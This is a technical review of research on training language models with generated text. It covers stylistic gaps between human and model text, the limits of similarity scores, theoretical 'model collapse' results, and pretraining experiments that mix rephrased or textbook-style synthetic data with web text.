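A cleaner test compares human and generated text on the same subject and in the same form. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* for conversations, introductions to academic papers, how-to guides, stories and BBC news reports. They wrote a request based on information about each human text, such as a paper's abstract or a story's original prompt, and had seven open instruction-tuned models each write a counterpart. The models sampled at temperature 1 with no cutoff, so sampling rules cannot explain the results.

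Nieth and colleagues cut every text to about 400 tokens, took 600 from each source and counted 67 grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs. They compared the counts using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which depends on how similar texts are within each source and between the two:

MMD² = (average similarity among human texts) + (average similarity among generated texts) − 2 × (average similarity between human and generated texts)

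If the three averages are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, MMD² is 0.4. If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal, so MMD² is close to zero.

The measured distance, MMD², is never exactly zero in practice, because two samples of human text also differ by chance. Nieth and colleagues therefore repeatedly drew pairs of human samples, and MMD² between them rarely exceeded about 0.0025. Every model exceeded that level in every genre. Including up to three human examples in the request reduced the distance in some cases but never closed the gap. The generated texts varied less than the human ones in four of the five genres and more in the fifth, conversation.

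*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses a similar baseline, scaling each model's stylistic shift by the normal variation between consecutive passages of human text. Without such a baseline, a distance score is hard to interpret.

The stylistic gap depends partly on how developers tuned the model. For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart and Markey also built parallel sets of human and generated text by giving models about 500 words of a human text and having them write the next 500. According to the abstract of the published version (2025), the differences persisted in larger models and were greater for instruction-tuned models than for base models.

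*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises evidence that instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses (such as "smiling at the crowd") two to five times as often as people did, and that GPT-4o used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than a hundred times as often. It also describes a classifier that correctly identified whether a passage came from a person or from one of six models 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Some of its errors were confusing one model with another, so the 66% figure understates how well it could separate people from models.

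Schaffelder and Gatt's data cover more than style. Their human answers come from Dolly-15k, whose questions range from factual queries to creative writing, and models answered the same questions.

| Measure | Human answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median perplexity under Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.04 | 2.60 |
| Variety of phrasing (0 to 100) | 89.2 | 79.6 |
| Variety of meaning (average distance between sentences) | 0.971 | 0.951 |
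| Average length relative to human answers | 1 | 3.1 |

The perplexity figure for model answers excludes Llama's own answers. The gap in predictability therefore remains when the questions are the same, but not all of it reflects what the models learned. They generated these answers at temperature 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9, which makes text more predictable. The length of the answers also makes them more predictable, because later words are easier to predict when more text precedes them. Longer answers can also make phrasing look less varied, because they have more chances to share phrases.

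The difference in meaning is much smaller. Schaffelder and Gatt think this is because different models tend to give similar content when asked general questions. Earlier results for stories, which give the writer much more freedom, showed a clear loss of variety in meaning. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts in which Zhivar Sourati and colleagues also found that language models make writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning.

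### Does any measure predict what a learner will learn?

A measure of similarity is useful to a developer only if it helps predict the results of training, and the evidence that such measures do is mixed. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data from private records, cites work from 2023 in which ranking candidate models by perplexity on held-out text gave nearly the same order as ranking them by downstream performance. MAUVE predicted performance about equally well.

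*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) found that training on synthetic samples with no measurable similarity in meaning to GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, raised scores as much as training on more similar samples did. It also found that a small Qwen model learned most from its own output and least from that of unrelated models. The value of the data therefore depends partly on the learner, which a score that compares only two bodies of text cannot measure.

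In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) therefore observed the learner during training instead of comparing the texts. Their data consists of labelled examples, such as a film review marked "positive". At each stage of training, they recorded the probability that the learner assigned to the correct label. An example's *confidence* is the average of these probabilities, its *variability* is their standard deviation, and its *correctness* is the share of stages at which the learner chose the right label.

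Suppose an example has two possible labels, and a model gives the correct one probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 at four stages. Confidence is the mean of these probabilities, 0.6, and variability is their standard deviation, about 0.25. Correctness is the share of stages at which the correct label is the more probable one, 0.75. Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy, those with low values of both are hard, and those with high variability are ambiguous. Researchers can plot all the examples to map a model-generated dataset, then compare the map with that of a human dataset.

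Lago and colleagues had six open models generate data for four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, identifying emotions in tweets, labelling parts of speech and analysing sentence structure. For sentiment and parts of speech, data from the largest model, Gemma 27B, produced maps much like those of the human data. Its emotion data contained no hard examples, and its sentence-structure data contained no easy ones. Prompts that asked for ambiguous examples, or included examples of different difficulty, had no consistent effect.

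Llama's sentiment data had a map close to the human one, yet a learner trained on it scored 40.7% on human reviews, compared with 58.1% for a learner trained on human data. This may be because the map records how easily a learner fits the labels in its training set, even if people would have chosen different labels. If a generator consistently marks lukewarm reviews as negative, a learner can easily pick up that rule and then misjudge human reviews.

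The maps did reveal a difference in how much a model can learn from easy examples. When Lago and colleagues kept only the third of the sentiment data with the highest confidence, human data gave a score of 56.5%. Synthetic data from four models gave between 17.6% and 38.6%, and random guessing among the five labels would average 20%. Easy generated examples seem to contain much less information than easy human ones. But the labelled datasets were small and the models were mostly older types, so the result may not apply to pretraining.

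The clearest failure of a similarity score comes from tests of factual knowledge. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, built a corpus about invented creatures, so that a learner could not already know the answers. They trained a generator on the corpus, had it write a synthetic version, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on that version. They then repeated the process with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any single record can influence the generator. The results for a 4-billion-parameter model were:

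| Training data | MAUVE | Accuracy on facts in about 200 records | Accuracy on facts in one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Original corpus | – | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary synthetic text | 0.83 | 92.5% | 2.1% |
| Private synthetic text | 0.73 | 3.9% | 0.8% |

With differential privacy, MAUVE fell only from 0.83 to 0.73, but the synthetic text lost nearly all the factual knowledge while keeping much of the corpus's style and structure. Most synthetic pretraining data is made without differential privacy, so the experiment is better evidence of MAUVE's weakness than of the quality of ordinary synthetic text.

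The ordinary synthetic text preserved about 96% of the improvement on common facts, but only about 30% on facts that appeared once. The 30% figure is rough, because the learner picked up few of these facts even from the original corpus. A 1-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. An average over all the questions could hide this loss if most of them were about common facts.

A missing subject can be just as hard to see in the standard scores. Suppose a generator matched human writing perfectly except that it never wrote about birds, the subject of 1% of human documents. The best possible classifier, judging one document at a time, would be right only 50.5% of the time about whether a person or the generator wrote it. With c = 5, MAUVE would be about 0.999, even if the bird documents had their own cluster. Yet a learner trained only on the generator's text would learn almost nothing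 about birds. If another generator covered every subject as people do but began each document with "Certainly!", a classifier could identify its output almost perfectly, but a learner trained on that output would lose very little.

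## Does theory predict a ceiling on learning from generated text?

Comparing two bodies of text does not show how much a learner will learn from either, so some researchers have studied imaginary learners simple enough to analyze exactly with mathematics. Two papers by overlapping teams are central to this debate. In both, a learner that trains only on generated text stops improving at some point. Their results differ when human and generated text are mixed. In one, a little human text eventually lifts the ceiling, while in the other, a little generated text is enough to create one.

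### A learner that only memorises

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob and colleagues start with a learner that can only memorise. There are infinitely many questions, each with one right answer, and the learner correctly answers only those it saw in training. The questions' frequencies follow Zipf's law, p_i ∝ i^(−β) with β > 1, where i is a question's frequency rank. A generator supplies the training examples. Its answers are always right, but it covers only the questions up to rank k, because a sampling rule cut off the rest or because its own training data never contained them.

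The learner fails on questions beyond rank k, which it never sees, and on questions within rank k that have not come up yet. After T training examples, its error on questions from people is

E = Σ_(i>k) p_i + Σ_(i≤k) p_i × (1 − q_i)^T

Here E is the total error, q_i is the frequency of question *i* in the generated data, and (1 − q_i)^T is the chance that none of the T examples contains that question.

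Both sums have simple approximations. Adding up i^(−β) over all ranks beyond k gives roughly k^(−(β−1)), apart from a constant. For the second sum, the learner is like the generator that only counts items: after T examples, it knows the questions up to about rank T^(1/β). Putting that rank in place of k gives the share of questions it has yet to learn, T^(−(β−1)/β). Together,

E ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

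The first term shrinks as the data grows, as B/D^α does in the scaling law. The second term does not contain T, so it sets a floor that more data does not lower.

Suppose β is 1.5 and k is 1,000. The two terms are equal when T = k^β, or about 32,000 examples, and progress stops near that point. The learner will never get the questions beyond rank 1,000 right. They make up (2/√1,000)/2.612, or about 2.4%, of what people ask, where 2.612 is the sum of i^(−1.5) over all ranks. The table shows the error calculated from the full sums, which keep the constants that the approximation drops. Its last column is for a mixture discussed below.

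| Training examples | All human | All generated | 99% generated, 1% human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.37% | 4.41% | 4.41% |
| 100,000 | 2.03% | 2.56% | 2.55% |
| 1 million | 0.94% | 2.42% | 2.35% |
| 10 million | 0.44% | 2.42% | 1.88% |
| 100 million | 0.20% | 2.42% | 0.94% |

With 10,000 training examples, it hardly matters whether people or a model produced them, so a developer who looked only at small training runs would conclude that generated data was as good as human data.

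If the cutoff exists because the generator learned from only T₀ human examples, k is about T₀^(1/β). The floor is then about T₀^(−(β−1)/β), which is the generator's error, so a better generator would lower it. The learner's error can't fall below this floor, and it gets there after about T₀ generated examples.

The height of the floor in practice depends heavily on β, so the theorem alone does not determine it. If β = 1.5, a generator that learned from ten billion human examples covers about 4.6 million questions and misses 0.04% of what people ask. If β = 1.1, it covers over a billion questions but still misses 12%. Word frequencies have an exponent near 1, but they are a poor guide to how often facts or skills come up.

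Dohmatob and colleagues also prove a version for learners with limited memory. It adds a third term that depends on memory size, so a learner with little enough memory reaches its own limit before the generator's.

### When rare items only become rarer

Tail narrowing leads to a milder result. Suppose the generator covers every question but with frequencies proportional to i^(−β′), where β′ is larger than β. After T examples the learner knows the questions up to about rank T^(1/β′), and the share of human questions beyond that rank gives

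E ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β′)

This error has no floor. With β = 1.5 and β′ = 2, ten times as much generated data cuts it 1.8-fold, while ten times as much human data would cut it 2.2-fold. The difference compounds, so with the constants included, matching a million human examples takes about 50 million generated ones, and matching ten million takes about a billion. Generated data would still be useful in principle long after it became too expensive to be worth producing.

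Dohmatob and colleagues state the range of β′ the wrong way round, as between 1 and β. An exponent in that range would make rare questions more common than they are in human text, and by the same formula the learner would improve faster than on human data. With β′ = 1.2, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error 2.6-fold. This learner remembers everything it sees, so human text repeats common material far more often than it needs. It would learn faster from a generator designed to overproduce rare items, provided the generator reproduced them correctly.

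### What a little human text adds

Suppose a fraction π of the training examples comes from people and the rest from the generator with the cutoff. A question beyond rank k appears only in the human part, so its frequency in the mixture is π × p_i. The most common of these questions has a frequency of about k^(−β) among people, so the learner should first meet it after about k^β/π examples, and the plateau ends there. With k = 1,000 and π = 1%, this takes about 3.2 million examples, a hundred times as many as it took to reach the plateau.

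Beyond the plateau, the error is about (πT)^(−(β−1)/β), the same as from training on the πT human examples alone. In the table, 100 million examples of the mixture give the same error as a million human examples. At that size, the other 99 million neither lower nor raise the error.

The ceiling disappears only if the amount of human text grows along with the total. If a developer has only 10,000 human examples, the error never falls below 2.35%, however many generated ones they add. The theorem is therefore less reassuring for a developer who turned to generated text because human text was running out.

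The same mathematics shows that generated data can help when human data is scarce. A learner with 1,000 human examples has an error of 9.4%, and adding 9,000 examples from this generator cuts it to 4.4%. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest this may help explain why text from a stronger generator often improves a model.

Dohmatob and colleagues also ask whether a developer could buy only the missing part of the tail. The purchased data has to begin almost exactly where the generator stops, which is rank 1,000 in the example. Starting at rank 1,032 leaves only 0.04% of human questions out of reach, while starting at rank 2,000 leaves out 0.7%. They call data that begins too deep in the tail "worthless" because a floor remains, but by their own formula, starting at rank 2,000 still lowers the floor from 2.4% to 0.7%.

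### Tests on arithmetic and Wikipedia

The closest experimental match to the theory uses the transformer that Dohmatob and colleagues trained to find greatest common divisors. After training it on 300 million examples, they used it as a generator and trained new models on its answers. The number of divisors up to 100 that a model gets right depends on the base in which the numbers are written. In bases 10, 1000, 2023 and 4913, the generators got 13, 22, 16 and 17 right. After training on a billion generated examples, the new models matched these counts exactly. Models trained on a billion correct examples got between 31 and 33 right.

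Early in training, generated data sometimes worked better than correct data. After 60 million examples in base 1000, models trained on generated data had learned 22 divisors, compared with 13 for models trained on correct data. Dohmatob and colleagues think the generator's answers smooth away the hard cases, which gives a model a cleaner signal early in training.

They also mixed the two kinds of data and recorded when a model first learned a divisor that its generator had not learned. In base 2023, this took 530 million examples with only correct data, 790 million when 27% of the data was generated, and 1.14 billion when half was. If the wait is inversely proportional to π, the share of correct data, the two mixtures should have taken about 730 million and 1.06 billion examples, which is close to the observed results. With 73% generated data, it should have taken about 2 billion, but none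 of the ten models in any of the three bases succeeded before the runs ended, most of them after about 3 billion examples.

Dohmatob and colleagues think the runs were probably too short. Another possibility is that the generator breaks an assumption of the theorem by answering the hard pairs of numbers wrongly instead of omitting them. For example, it gives 10 as the greatest common divisor of 210 and 140, when the right answer is 70. When 73% of the data is generated, wrong answers to such pairs outnumber right ones. A learner that adopts the more common answer would keep getting these pairs wrong, however long it trained.

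Dohmatob and colleagues tested this on real text with Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, and about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. A generator took the first 96 tokens of each passage and wrote the next 32. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama on the generated endings and measured its loss on the human ones. As the amount of training data grew, its improvement tapered off sooner than it did for a copy trained on human endings. Mixing in 2% of the human data reduced the damage considerably, and the loss began to fall again after a pause, as the theorem predicts.

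The generator sampled with top-p 0.9 and temperature 0.9, so some of the tapering comes from settings a developer could change. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of missing knowledge.

### How a small share of generated data can stop progress

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the harsher result. Its learner fits a single linear rule instead of memorising separate answers, predicting a number *y* from *d* inputs by giving each input a weight. The answers in human examples follow one set of weights, w₁, plus random noise. Generated examples have the same kinds of inputs, but their answers follow a slightly different set, w₂. The examples are not labelled by source, and the learner chooses the weights that fit all of them best.

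If a share *s* of a very large training set is generated, the learner ends up with a compromise:

w = (1 − s) × w₁ + s × w₂

Its weights are off by s × (w₂ − w₁). The error is the square of the difference between its prediction and the correct value, so the floor is proportional to s². With n training examples, noise of variance σ², and c² for the error of a learner that follows the generator's rule exactly,

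E ≈ σ²d/n + s²c²

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second doesn't shrink unless *s* does. Suppose there is one input, the true weight is 2 and the generator's weight is 3. Even with unlimited data, a learner whose data is 1% generated settles on 2.01 instead of 2.

According to the abstract, "as little as 1%" of generated data can cause model collapse, which here means that more data stops helping after a single round of training. But with a 1% share, the error floor is only one ten-thousandth of the floor for purely generated data. If σ² equals c², this floor matches the ordinary error only when there are 10,000 training examples per input, compared with four for a 50% share.

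Part of the alarm over this result comes from the term "model collapse". In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, ranging from a catastrophic rise in error to any change in the scaling law. A tiny error floor can therefore count as collapse under one definition and be negligible under another.

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues found the predicted flattening in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Their evidence from language is weaker. They trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple children's stories and imitations written by a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. A larger share of imitations slowed improvement, but the curves had not reached a plateau, though the researchers expected one eventually. The original stories, treated as real data, were written by Mixtral, a larger language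 model, so the experiment compares one model's text with another model's imitations of it, not with human writing.

Larger models also had this problem. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained only on the imitations, deeper networks did better than shallow ones up to about 10 billion tokens but worse beyond about 30 billion. A larger model can more closely fit both the human pattern and the generator's errors.

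### Why the two theories disagree

The generator in *A Tale of Tails* omits information, while the one in *Strong Model Collapse* produces errors. A learner can fill in an omission from one human example, but if thousands of generated examples pull its weights in the wrong direction, human examples can only dilute their influence.

Ordinary text involves both problems. A generator may never mention where an obscure poet was born, or it may invent a birthplace. It also uses some words too often, and a learner that imitates a mixture of human and generated text will partly reproduce this overuse. Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge in *A Tale of Tails* that their mixing theorem cannot hold in its pure form when the learner must reproduce probabilities, because the mixture's distribution differs from that of human text. In their simulations of this case, learning slows in the middle and then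 speeds up again, but that difference still limits how far the learner's error can fall.

The floor in *Strong Model Collapse* depends on several further assumptions, including that the generator's error, c², stays fixed as the learner's data grows. If the generator learned the same linear rule from n₀ human examples, c² is about σ²d/n₀, which shrinks as n₀ grows. A learner whose data is half generated then has a floor of a quarter of the generator's error, so it can end up more accurate than its generator.

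For the floor to hold, the learner must also see both sources until the end of training. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) derived the same s² floor for a learner that updates its weights one example at a time. They then showed that the floor vanishes if all the generated examples come before the human ones.

Another assumption is that the learner cannot tell the sources apart. If each example were labelled with its source, the learner could fit a separate set of weights to each source and use the right set in the test. Text usually contains clues to its source. A language model that recognises the style of generated text could, in principle, learn the patterns of that text without applying them to everything else.

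The paper defines synthetic data as "any training data from a distribution which deviates" from that of the test data, whether a person or a model produced it. By this definition, Reddit posts are synthetic if the test data consists of encyclopedia articles, and a small share of them in the training data should stop progress too. But developers have always trained language models on mixtures of very different human sources, and the models have kept improving. Either floors of this kind are usually too low to notice, or language models are good at keeping sources apart.

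Giving generated examples a smaller fixed weight still leaves a floor on the linear learner's error unless that weight is zero. As human data becomes plentiful, the best weight for generated data approaches zero. With little human data, some weight on generated examples can still help because they reduce the effect of noise. For this more practical case, *Beyond Real Data* (2025) offers a method for estimating the best ratio of synthetic to real data in advance.

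### Learners that can generalise

The memorising learner fails on every question it has not seen. Language models often do better, because they can infer new answers from old ones. In the example with a cutoff at rank 1,000, a learner that worked out half the missing answers would have a floor of 1.2% instead of 2.4%, and one that worked out all of them would have no floor.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, add generalisation to the theory. Their learner can answer unseen questions correctly, with a probability that falls as the questions get rarer, and it sometimes fails on questions it has seen. It still learns in three phases when trained on a mixture of human and generated data. It improves quickly until about k^β examples, then hardly at all until about k^β/π, and then again as human examples of the tail build up. They observed the same pattern in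 an image classification task with many rare categories. Generalisation reduces the error without changing when the plateau begins and ends, assuming the learner is worst at guessing the rarest answers.

How much a learner can infer depends on what is missing from the data. It can learn an arbitrary fact, such as a poet's birthplace, only if the data contains it. But a short procedure finds the greatest common divisor of any pair of numbers, so a learner that discovered the procedure from easy pairs could solve the hard ones, although the transformers in the experiment did not. The theoretical case for a ceiling is therefore stronger for arbitrary facts than for skills that rest on general rules.

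### Human text as the standard

Both theories assume that the test data and the human training data come from the same distribution. Human data then has no floor by definition, and data from any other distribution can only be worse in the long run. Real training rarely meets this assumption. Developers train on web pages but want a model that can write clearly, solve problems and answer questions accurately. Raw web text also differs from that target, so it can have a floor too.

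*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* provides some evidence for this. It trained models on unfiltered web pages, generated text and mixtures of the two, and tested them on Wikipedia articles and text from 14 other sources. It fitted scaling laws to the results to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size. The estimate was lower for every mixture than for web text alone. The paper concludes that the collapse papers rest on stylised mathematics and simplistic language experiments, and that their predictions do not extend to pretraining in general.

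The criticism of the experiments is fair, but the estimated floors are extrapolations. The training runs stopped at 200 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters, and small errors in a fitted curve can become large when it is extended to infinity. The fit would also miss a floor that appeared only with much more data. Results differed between kinds of generated data. Mixtures with rephrased text showed no sign of the predicted damage, whereas textbook-style text partly followed the predicted pattern.

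If the learner only has to give correct answers, a floor caused by missing topics still matters, but one caused by differences in style does not.

### Filtering the generated data

Both theories assume that nobody inspects the generated data before training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) drops this assumption for linear regression, the setting of *Strong Model Collapse*. It identifies conditions under which training on verifier-approved examples improves the learner instead of degrading it. The outcome depends on the number of examples and the verifier's strictness and bias. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies whether such checks can make a model's own answers useful for training it without additional human answers. It cites experiments in which a verified selection of generated data worked much better than unverified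 data and, in some settings, better than the full human dataset.

A verifier can remove wrong answers from generated data, but it can't supply missing ones. Suppose a program checked every answer in the greatest-common-divisor data and threw out the wrong ones. The remaining data would no longer teach that the greatest common divisor of 210 and 140 is 10, but it still wouldn't contain the right answer, because the generator never produced it. The filtered data would have omissions but no errors, so the more optimistic mixing theorem would apply, and even a small share of correct human examples could eventually teach the missing answers.

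When the tail is only narrowed, a filter could in theory restore the human frequencies by discarding most of the common items. In the earlier example, with β = 1.5 and β′ = 2, correcting the frequencies up to rank 10,000 would require discarding about 98% of the generated data. The developer would also need to know how common each item is in human text, which the generator does not supply.

### How much do rare items matter?

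The theories weight each mistake by how often people ask the question. This makes the 2.4% floor look small, although the learner in that example knows the answers to only 1,000 questions out of an endless list. Its error would be 90% on an exam that drew evenly from the first 10,000 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly distinguish the average loss over all human data from the loss on rare data alone.

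The ceiling matters only if rare items matter. A learner that needs just the 100 most common questions would know nearly all of them after 10,000 generated examples. But rare items can be more important than their frequency suggests. A question about a rare disease may matter more than a thousand requests for a joke, and a group that produces little text may depend on a model knowing something about it. Schaeffer and colleagues think the popular fear that future models will be useless rests on unrealistic assumptions. They still expect future models to lose some of the tail, but say it is unclear how much they will lose or how fast.

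## Does pretraining once on generated text make a model worse?

Two groups tested single-round pretraining on a large scale in 2025 and reached conclusions that seem to conflict, largely because they generated different kinds of text and made different comparisons. Zhu and colleagues found that models predicted human text less well as the generated share of their training data grew, and concluded that developers should avoid fully generated text in pretraining. Feiyang Kang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, found that training on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text took only a fifth to a tenth as much data to reach the same loss as training on web text alone.

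### Replacing human text with Cosmopedia

Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from scratch on mixtures of Dolma and Cosmopedia, the two corpora whose statistics they had compared. They describe each mixture as 50 billion tokens, but their detailed results cover up to five passes over 8.4 billion tokens, or 42 billion in all. The total stayed fixed, so every generated token replaced a human one.

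They then measured perplexity on 22 parts of the Pile, a collection of text from sources such as court opinions, film subtitles and medical papers. They also tested the models on seven sets of questions about language, logic and general knowledge. The first column of results below is an average over the 22 parts:

| Generated share | Perplexity, all 22 parts | EuroParl | PubMed Central | Accuracy on seven tests |
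|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.4 | 30.7 | 15.5 | 41.7% |
| 25% | 22.3 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 40.7% |
| 50% | 23.9 | 42.0 | 15.9 | 41.6% |
| 75% | 27.0 | 56.3 | 16.9 | 41.2% |
| 100% | 49.3 | 129.8 | 23.9 | 40.3% |

Average perplexity rises at every step, but about four fifths of the increase comes at the last one, when the remaining human text is removed. The increase also varies a lot by subject. Perplexity more than quadrupled on EuroParl, which contains the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. Cosmopedia is mainly in English, so a model trained on nothing else had little chance to learn Danish or Greek. Perplexity rose by only about half on PubMed Central, which consists of medical papers and is closer to textbooks in style. On computer code, as on average, most of the increase came at the last step. Perplexity was 4.2 with human data, 5.3 with 75% Cosmopedia and 12.0 with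 Cosmopedia alone. The increase seems to come from missing material, which a modest amount of human text can supply.

The mixtures may have done worse because they contained less human text. Results that Zhu and colleagues report from earlier in training allow a rough check. After 8.4 billion tokens, the model trained only on human text had a perplexity of 43.6 on Wikipedia articles and 45.9 on a set of web pages. The model trained on 75% Cosmopedia finished at 43.0 and 47.3, having read 10.5 billion tokens of human text (about 2.1 billion, read five times) and 31.5 billion of Cosmopedia. The generated tokens seem to have contributed almost nothing, but they did little harm beyond replacing human text. The memorising learner in *A Tale of Tails* behaves the same way after its plateau.

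A second model, OLMo with 237 million parameters, did even better with a small share of Cosmopedia. When Zhu and colleagues replaced a quarter of its human text with Cosmopedia, perplexity went from 187 to 186 on Wikipedia articles and fell from 86 to 82 on scientific papers. Replacing half raised perplexity to 260 and 98, respectively.

The question-answering tests are weak evidence of harm, though Zhu and colleagues say they confirm it. GPT-2's average score was only 1.4 points lower with all-generated data than with all-human data, and about two thirds of that drop came from a single test of yes-or-no questions. Its score on easy science questions rose from 44.4% to 46.3%. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, every version scored between 49.7% and 52.4%. Models this small perform too poorly on such tests for the scores to separate good training data from bad.

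The paper calls its result "non-iterative model collapse", meaning harm after a single round. Training on Cosmopedia alone clearly makes prediction much worse. With a mixture containing 25% Cosmopedia, perplexity is about 4% higher, which few people would call a collapse.

### A thousand models and three kinds of generated text

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with between 100 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Their human text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model turned samples of it into three kinds of generated text:

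- Wikipedia-style rewrites, which restate a page in clear, formal English
- question-and-answer rewrites, which turn a page into a list of questions with answers
- textbooks, for which the model first drew up a ten-chapter outline from a web page and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone

One of their examples is a page selling a cooling system for a Porsche, with "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". The Wikipedia-style rewrite put the specifications into full sentences. In the question-and-answer rewrite, the question was what the stock unit's cooling area is, and the answer was that it is 100% more than the stock unit. Even a rewrite can introduce nonsense, though it usually stays close to its source. A generated textbook can differ much more from its source, because the generator no longer has the page as input when it writes a chapter.

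The main experiments used each kind of text alone and in mixtures with one third or two thirds web text. Kang and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 English-language parts of the Pile, leaving out code and mathematics. They then fitted a scaling law with one term for model size and another for data:

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters. As before, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. Kang and colleagues fitted the constants separately for each mixture.

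Rephrased text alone was no better than web text. Mixing the two was much better than either, and it made little difference whether the mixture was one third or two thirds rephrased text. Textbooks alone were notably worse than web text. A mixture with two thirds textbooks was also worse, but one with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens.

The "5-10x" speed-up can correspond to a small difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as data grows. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.8, of which more data could remove 0.3, and that this removable part shrinks as D^(−0.3), where D is the number of training tokens. A mixture that reached 2.8 with a fifth of the tokens would reach about 2.7 with all of them. That gain is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the model five times as good. The speed-up also counts only the learner's training and leaves out the compute used to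 generate the text.

Kang and colleagues say their textbook results show patterns that the model-collapse papers predict. The textbooks did raise the loss, but not at the stage that *A Tale of Tails* predicts. In that paper, generated data looks as good as human data at first and does its harm later, when the learner has learned all it can from the generator. Here the textbooks did the most harm in small training runs, and the one-third mixture went from behind to ahead as the amount of data grew. Textbooks may simply be an inefficient way to learn the styles in the test set, which would matter less as the learner trains on more web text.

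### How much to mix in, and which generator to use

Kang and colleagues trained about 400 further models, with up to 1 billion parameters and on up to 50 billion tokens, to find the best share of generated text in the training data. For Wikipedia-style rewrites, the best share was about 30% at every scale. For question-and-answer rewrites, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in the largest. For generated textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and grew with scale.

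The 30% figure is inexact, because the shares listed for this search are 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 50% and 100%, with nothing between 20% and 50%. It is safer to conclude that a mix with a substantial minority of rephrased text worked best.

The best share of generated text also varies between studies. In 2026, Niklaus and colleagues tested shares from 10% to 90% and found the best results between 60% and 80%. Every share they tried beat the web baseline. Their rewriting formats differed from those of Kang and colleagues, and they scored models on answering questions rather than on loss on human text. A model needs plenty of ordinary prose to learn to predict it, but may need much less to answer questions about a passage.

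Both studies found that a very large generator is unnecessary. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages, then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing up to 20% rewritten text. Text from the 8B generator was consistently better than text from the 3B one. The 70B generator's Wikipedia-style rewrites were consistently worse than the 8B generator's, and its question-and-answer rewrites were about equal. These runs lasted only 5 billion tokens, so they could have missed a benefit from the larger generator that appears only with longer training.

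Niklaus and colleagues put the threshold lower. Learners with 6.2 billion parameters scored 14.4 with a 270-million-parameter generator, 16.9 with a 1B generator, 17.1 with 12B and 16.7 with 27B. Identical runs varied by up to about half a point, so the last three scores are practically equal. A 4B generator did help with a more complicated rewriting prompt. Rewriting a page takes less knowledge than writing one, which probably explains why a small model is enough, so the result may not hold for writing textbooks.

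### What happens with larger models?

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* projects that models trained only on rephrased text will fall behind web-trained models as they grow. On the paper's evidence, the abstract's claim that rephrased data shows "no degradation in performance in foreseeable scales" therefore holds for mixtures but not for rephrased text alone. The advantage of the one-third textbook mixture also shrinks with model size, and a two-thirds share of rewrites becomes slightly worse than one third.

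The projections are also shaky. Kang and colleagues checked their fits by predicting the loss of 3-billion-parameter models from models of up to 2 billion, and were off by 0.30% on average. When they predicted the loss at 200 billion tokens from runs of up to 100 billion, the error was 0.41%. These errors are small, but the tests extrapolate only by a factor of 1.5 or 2, while the projections go from 3 billion to 400 billion parameters and from 100 billion to 8 trillion tokens.

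The projection for larger models also holds the data at 50 billion tokens. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model should train on 8 trillion tokens, 160 times as many, so no developer would train the model in the projection. In the formula, increasing N with D fixed shrinks the first term towards zero and leaves B/D^β + E. A model can therefore have a higher loss because its data has a higher floor, E, or because 50 billion tokens of that data is too little. The paper's estimates support the second explanation, since E is lower for Wikipedia-style rewrites than for unfiltered web text.

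Other experiments have found no sign that mixtures lose their value as models get moderately larger. Niklaus and colleagues repeated their training runs with models of four sizes, from 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters, and the gain from generated text stayed between 4.7 and 5.2 points. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that its rephrased data kept an advantage over another synthetic dataset at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Neither study trained models close to the size of the largest commercial ones.

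### The closest text was not the best teacher

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the best training data is the data most similar to the test text. They counted how often each token appeared in each corpus and calculated the KL divergence between those frequencies and the frequencies in the test text. Unfiltered web text was closest to the test sets and covered the widest range of tokens. Generated text covered a slightly narrower range. But models trained only on web text had a higher loss than models trained on data that was one third rewrites.

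Adding the rewrites moved the training data further from the test text by this measure, but still made the learner better at predicting that text. This is the most direct evidence so far that data less similar to human text can be more useful for training.

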